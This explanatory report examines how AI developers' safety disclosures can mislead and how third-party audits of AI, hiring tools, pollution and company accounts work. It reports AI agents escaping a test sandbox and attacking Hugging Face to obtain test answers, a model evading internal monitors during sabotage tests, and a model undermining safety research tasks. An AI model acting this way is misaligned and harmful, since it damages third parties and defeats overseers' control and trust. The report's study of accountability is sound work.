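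Anthropic's September 2026 report is fairly clear about what was tested. Unless it states otherwise, the results come from the final versions, and Anthropic names the configuration tested in each section. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, better shows the underlying abilities, while Fable 5.1 is what ordinary customers get. OpenAI likewise warns that most of its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra omit the extra protections around the public product, whereas its tests of behaviour towards under-18s include the protections for that age group. It also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch.

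### Missing conditions, baselines and uncertainty

The same model can look unchanged or improved depending on the format of the questions. In its o3 report, OpenAI gave results for a virology test that asked for a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that this dangerous ability had stopped growing. Reed and colleagues point to later results from SecureBio, which created the test. SecureBio used a harder format in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI disclosed the format but not what it implied. It can hardly be blamed for this, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

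A score also means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, which showed that it had improved but not whether it performed well. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had answered a harder format than the model, so the comparison somewhat favours the model. A developer might leave out human scores because collecting them is expensive or because the available ones come from a different version of the test, but these experts' scores had already been published.

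A developer can make the same result look good or bad by choosing what to compare it with. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than one recent model, Claude Opus 5, and better than two others, Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A company that wanted good news could have mentioned only the two favourable comparisons, but Anthropic included all three in its summary.

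Small tests need a margin of error. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. If a model answers 70% of 33 independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is about 16 points either way, so the result is compatible with 54% to 86%. A developer that reports only the 70%, beside a threshold of 80%, makes a very uncertain result look like a clear pass. Reed and colleagues checked three reports, all of which included the same virology test. They found labelled margins for that test only in Google DeepMind's report, which was also the only one without human scores. In the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI gives 95% margins for its tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks.

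Reports can also omit details about the people who did the testing and the material they used. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. An outside tester who could only send messages to a finished product would miss things that someone with full access could find, but a report may describe the work of both as "external testing". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what outsiders would need to check common kinds of safety claim. For one kind of claim, these include the system that scored the model's answers during training and the evaluation software, which developers almost never release.

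Mistakes in describing a test are easy to make, so publishing corrections makes a report more credible. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. In September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 problems in a web-search test in unintended ways, reran them without the leaks, and lowered one of the model's scores from 86.81% to 86.57%. It disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring configuration for the single-agent set-up, a limitation that outsiders could not have guessed.

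Complete documentation offers only limited protection against misleading reports, because a developer can describe a weak test in full detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for presenting published test results, warns that developers may treat a high score for complete documentation as evidence of good testing.

### Aggregates and redactions

If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in nine categories and 60% in the tenth, its average is 94.2%. A reader who sees only the average would probably think the model is safe, even if the tenth category is biological weapons. The average leaves out each category's score and weight. Companies also have an ordinary reason to use averages, since few people would read a report with several hundred results in its summary.

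Vague wording can hide a result as well as an average can. AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic, in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, described the model's performance on three simulated networks only as "generally higher" than that of Claude Sonnet 3.7. The older model had already beaten two of the three, so the phrase could mean a small improvement or that the new model had beaten all three, which a reader worried about cyberattacks would most want to know.

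A developer may also publish a bad result in full but surround it with better news. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the system card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with reports from OpenAI and Google. The British government's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding, but in Simula's judgment it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the practice common across the industry. The criticism is partly subjective, because people can disagree about what belongs in a headline. Readers also need to know how often the older models undermined these tasks to judge how serious a sevenfold increase is.

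The summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 are more forthcoming. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models and responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often. OpenAI lists among the most important facts about GPT-6 Astra that its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

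Redaction is the hardest form of misleading compliance for outsiders to judge, because the security reasons given for it are often genuine. A reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage would have helped a terrorist or embarrassed the company. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish one sample question and answer from each test, with only the dangerous words removed. This usually leaves enough for a reader to judge how hard the test is and whether it is relevant to the threat. When a developer withheld details for security reasons, they gave it credit if a third party had attested to those details.

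## How have companies answered AI disclosure rules so far?

Only a few companies' responses to AI disclosure rules are well documented. The most common response has been to argue that the rule, or the part of it that mattered, did not apply. This is simpler than choosing a flattering test, and outsiders struggle to challenge the argument because the company holds most of the facts needed to check it.

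### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, two and a half years before SB 53. It covers bias in hiring software rather than catastrophic risk, but it also makes companies arrange tests of a system they use and publish the results. An employer that screens or scores candidates with an automated tool must have the tool independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

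The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening stage, so the women's ratio is 0.8, their pass rate divided by the men's. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, though this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure.

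In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so other sectors may differ, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

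These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software, the law may cover only one of them, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be withholding an unfavorable audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used these tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use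 them for New York jobs.

As in Dye's analysis, employers with bad news can hide among those with nothing to disclose, and some evidence suggests that they did. Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8 (either 96% or 98%, based on the paper's figures). But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the study began, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

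An employer with a bad audit has good reason not to publish it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuous violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, which took hundreds of hours, had found more audits by November 2024, but still only 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The law probably doesn't cover some of that software, so the gap overstates any evasion. The researchers also noticed that employers and auditors were posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results.

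Missing data made some of the published ratios hard to trust. In the example above, suppose another 30 women applied without stating their sex and none got through. The women's true rate would be 40 out of 130, or 31%, and the ratio would be 0.62 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants like these, they found that the audited tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

The city's enforcement agency caught very little of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency waited for complaints instead of looking for violations, but three-quarters of the comptroller's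 test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It also had not consulted the city's technology office.

The agency has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, such as asking for interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. That should help, because complaints are a poor way to enforce this law when candidates may never learn that software rejected them.

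### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a framework

SB 53's thresholds are based on computation and revenue, so it is harder for a large AI developer to argue that the law doesn't cover it. But the law also requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, so the developer can still dispute what it promised there.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains three passages that bear on what should have happened next:

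- The safeguards listed for High hacking ability include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". The list attaches no further condition.
- The description of the risk, in the neighbouring column, warns about models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.
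- A separate table covers long-range autonomy. If a model with that ability is also High in any category, OpenAI must write a report on its misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 because it did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in its framework in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI had already called the framework's wording ambiguous in the model's safety report. It said there that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

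The critics' reading fits the text better than OpenAI's, but by less than they suggest. The list includes the safeguard without a condition. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguard would also add little, because the separate table already calls for a misalignment report when a model has both abilities. But the only misalignment danger described beside the list involves autonomy, so a reader could reasonably connect the safeguard to autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity, and neither did the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version that predates the dispute, says only that High hacking ability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards.

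OpenAI's claim about the model's autonomy is harder to defend. In the safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks a model performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the proxy results. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI could not be sure of its claim.

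The safety report contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But it failed every challenge in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that the model did. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy either, but in that case it assumed that the model lacked it, which meant the company did not have to apply the disputed safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

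The critics found most of their evidence in OpenAI's own report, so it is hard to call this concealment. But OpenAI explained what the promise meant only when it released the first model to trigger it, and it put off correcting the framework until a later version. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, the company should have fixed it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they choose themselves.

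The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has come to light.

### The same framework after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to get the answers to a hacking test. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), Johnston argues that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asks where the safeguards were. That is a fair question about July, but the attack involved newer models and so doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

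Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not meet that description. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That seems closer to what happened, but what counts as new or well defended is debatable. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report.

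In August, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI also tightened its security and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. These expensive steps are some evidence that a framework can restrain a company.

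But some work on Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI did not say whether those controls met the "Critical standard" that its framework requires for development to continue, so outsiders can't tell whether it fully kept its promise.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

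OpenAI's August announcement supports part of this. The company wrote that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or experiment in which models used tools. No court has yet decided whether the company's assurances were misleading. The answer depends on their exact wording and on whether a reasonable reader would have thought they covered all of its experiments.

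The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These counts are the closest the AI record comes to a comparison between a company's public account and a fuller internal one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two counts may define losing control differently, and some incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. A dated list with a sentence on each incident would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the public doesn't have one.

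Investigators apparently don't have a full account of OpenAI's incidents. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and supplied mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026) focuses on this alleged obstruction in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

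OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* partly supports this point, reporting that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. But other companies' breakouts have no bearing on whether OpenAI's own assurances were accurate.

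The state brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, most likely because SB 53 did not cover the attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack even though, according to the state, it fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents listed in SB 53 involve death or injury, and there is no report that the attack caused either.

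The older laws are much broader. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so the state can challenge misleading assurances without showing that a catastrophe nearly happened. Nuisance law lets the state ask a judge to stop conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations and held both OpenAI entities liable for each, the total would be $400,000. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and binding orders about OpenAI's practices, which could cost the company far more.

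### Disputed launches and weaker promises at other companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies were following them. One attempt is Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project. The group wants stricter rules and made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so its choice of cases is not neutral, but it includes some of the companies' replies.

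In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said that it had run further tests and that they confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report.

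Gallagher suspects Deep Think was already running on the newer model. If so, the public used a new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the old one. The timing is only weak evidence, and a mode that spends longer on each problem can score much higher without a new underlying model. Google could have settled the question by naming the exact version and publishing the extra tests.

Promises like Google's let the company decide when they apply. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly promised to publish its safety findings "with each frontier model release", but OpenAI decides which releases are frontier models.

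xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself a much more precise limit. Its framework of August 2025, which came six months after the company's own deadline, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher replies that a model which acts on its own may be more dangerous if it is dishonest, not less.

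Gallagher reports that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. A company could get that score by adjusting its model or its test to fall under the limit, or by making its model slightly more honest. Only a cluster of such scores over many releases would be good evidence of manipulation, and xAI has not published enough scores to show whether there is one.

Anthropic changed its promises instead of disputing what they covered. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic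 dropped the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy as well.

Gallagher treats the two documents as an attempt to minimize legal commitments, and that may well be right. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise any company to promise less once the state can fine it for breaking a promise. SB 53 lets companies do this because it sets no minimum strength for the safeguards they promise. The attorney general could find that Anthropic had fully followed its compliance framework without learning whether it had kept its stronger promises.

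Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has given the most direct account so far of how such promises affect a company from the inside. He wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Outsiders can't check that, but his account does confirm that a single finding could matter a great deal to the company and that at least some of the people involved felt that pressure. Without the commitment to pause, Anthropic's staff may find it easier to report that a model is dangerous, but the public has less assurance that the company will stop if they do.

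## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

Many disputes over AI companies' safety promises remain open because the people who could settle them work for the company. The usual remedy is a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's claims and reports its conclusion. In most industries, however, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers could compare auditors' pollution readings with independent ones.

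### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the audit results were unreliable, even though the formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. But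 plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

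- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made the backchecks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

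Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

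Bunching, an unusual cluster of values just inside a limit, can have innocent causes. Plants may clean up just enough to pass, or officials may have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case the backcheck readings would have bunched too, but they didn't. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

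| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and backchecks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |

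False reporting fell sharply, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that it did not end.

The improvement came from changing the audit firms' incentives rather than from using better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules.

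About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, as one would expect if truthful reports changed a plant's behaviour when they were likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

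### Why the separate effects are hard to tell apart

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but not backchecked can keep the money and invent the readings. Backchecks do little if the plant can still choose its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to cover the cost of sampling.

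The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors apparently became more truthful in response to the bonus, although something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately on plants under the old system when one of their clients had recently been backchecked.

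The bonus formula, as published, averages the differences between an auditor's readings and the backchecks, so a reading that is far too high can cancel one that is far too low. Anyone copying the formula should fix this.

The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, and the new rules did not change that. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

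### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income if it annoyed Enron.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, a job managers had often controlled. It also barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. Larger companies had to pay their auditor for a formal opinion (an attestation) on whether their financial controls worked. The Act also made executives personally certify the accounts, a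 measure that relies more on penalties than on auditing.

The largest change was public inspection of the auditors. Before the Act, American audit firms largely reviewed one another. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

Congress left the basic arrangement alone, so companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Studies of the Act therefore show what happens when a public body checks auditors whose clients still pay them, but not what would happen if somebody else paid.

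Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) that audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors reported more faults in their audits of clients' controls. In an adverse opinion, the auditor declares that the client has a material weakness, which is a flaw in its controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could go unnoticed. The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, so many of the warnings were deserved, even if firms also wanted to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose, which fits with auditors doing more work. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because inspectors did not assign faults at random, although the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year.

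Foreign audit firms with clients listed in the United States are also subject to PCAOB inspection, and the inspectors reached different firms at different times. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020), Nemit Shroff found that after an audit firm was inspected, its client companies raised more outside capital and invested more. Investors seem to have trusted the accounts more once they knew that somebody had checked the auditor. This finding is evidence about the accounts' credibility, and it only partly answers whether they had become more accurate.

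Smaller listed companies show what can happen when no auditor checks a company's report on its own financial controls. They must publish such a report, but the law exempts them from paying an auditor for an opinion on it. In 2017, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies wrongly reported that their controls were sound, and the weaknesses they left unfixed lowered their earnings by an estimated $719 million. The researchers also estimated that the misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. The losses are harder to measure than the savings because they depend on an estimate of how many weaknesses went unreported, but the result suggests that a client-paid auditor is considerably better than none.

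### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years both agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds that gave S&P the strongest incentive to rate generously, either because the issuer was likely to pay large fees or because its credit was weaker.

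A conflict of interest seems the most likely cause of the rise in S&P's ratings, because the rise was confined to lucrative or doubtful clients. The higher ratings could still have been accurate. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, or issuers may have given it better information once they became its customers. But neither possibility explains very well why only those clients' ratings rose. Consistent with a conflict of interest, later work that Duflo and colleagues cite found that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one disagreed more about a company when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

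### Reputation and liability

Defenders of client-paid auditing reasonably reply that a large audit firm has thousands of clients and earns little from any one of them. If it approves false accounts and the truth comes out, investors will sue and other clients may leave. In the deterrence condition B > pF + c, the gain B from pleasing one client is much smaller than the possible loss F. Duflo and colleagues accept that firms in concentrated markets have better reasons to protect their reputations, and they found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat.

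Arthur Andersen is an awkward example for both sides. The fees Enron paid were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm within a year. Yet the risk of such a loss did not keep the audit honest. One likely reason is that the Houston partners who handled the account had far more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm did. They may also have thought that nobody would find out.

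A reputation for accuracy helps an auditor only if its customers want accuracy. Many plants in Gujarat wanted a cheap audit that they would pass, so auditors gained more from being known as lenient.

Reputation and liability will probably be weaker checks on auditors in AI than in finance. If three specialist firms audit six large developers, each developer supplies on average half of an auditor's income from this work. Errors are also less likely to be discovered. A company with false accounts tends to run out of cash eventually, whereas a poor evaluation of a model's ability to help with biological weapons may never be noticed. Reputation would matter more if insurers or large customers began insisting on auditors they trusted.

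### The audit in Illinois

Illinois legislators backed the state's law, which requires a yearly audit from 2028, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also had an audit clause, but legislators dropped it. The table compares the Illinois audit with the arrangements in Gujarat and in finance, and with the promise six companies made to the White House in December 2026.

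| | Gujarat experiment | American company accounts | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Independent directors of the company | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | Central fund | The company | The developer | Not stated; presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges, by backcheck | PCAOB inspectors | Nobody named | Nobody named |
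| Who sets the standard that the firm must meet | Government | Outside accounting bodies | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | Not stated; companies are to set minimum internal standards |
| Who receives the report | Regulator and plant | Investors and the public | Public and state, after the developer's redactions | Not stated |

The text on the Illinois General Assembly's website rules out some obvious conflicts. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's results. The auditor must list the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method and the information reviewed. Most published AI evaluations leave out these details.

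The ban on payment by results covers only the current fee. Suppose an audit firm charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years. If its first report is critical, the developer must still pay that year's fee in full, but it can hire another firm the next year, and the auditor loses $8 million of expected work. The Act doesn't limit how long a developer may keep an auditor or how quickly it may drop one. It also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so a firm that sells testing or advice to a developer might still be able to audit it. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with that conflict by restricting what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

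A developer can also shop for a lenient auditor before audits become compulsory. Levi and colleagues suggest running a trial audit in advance to find and fix problems, which is sensible advice for an honest company. But the publication rule does not cover a voluntary trial in 2027, so a developer could privately try two or three firms and appoint the most lenient. Once compulsory audits start, it must publish each report within 30 days. This at least prevents a developer from paying for an audit and then declining to post it, as some clients did under New York City's hiring law.

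Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors to choose from at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The Act calls for work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed those standards for financial statements, and AI auditors have no settled equivalent.

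The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits are understandable when the documents could help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work afterwards.

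State officials will see less than the auditor does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted audit report. The developer redacts the report, sends that copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency, and keeps the original. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some originals, since the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. An attorney general might get an original by subpoena, but would first need a reason to request it.

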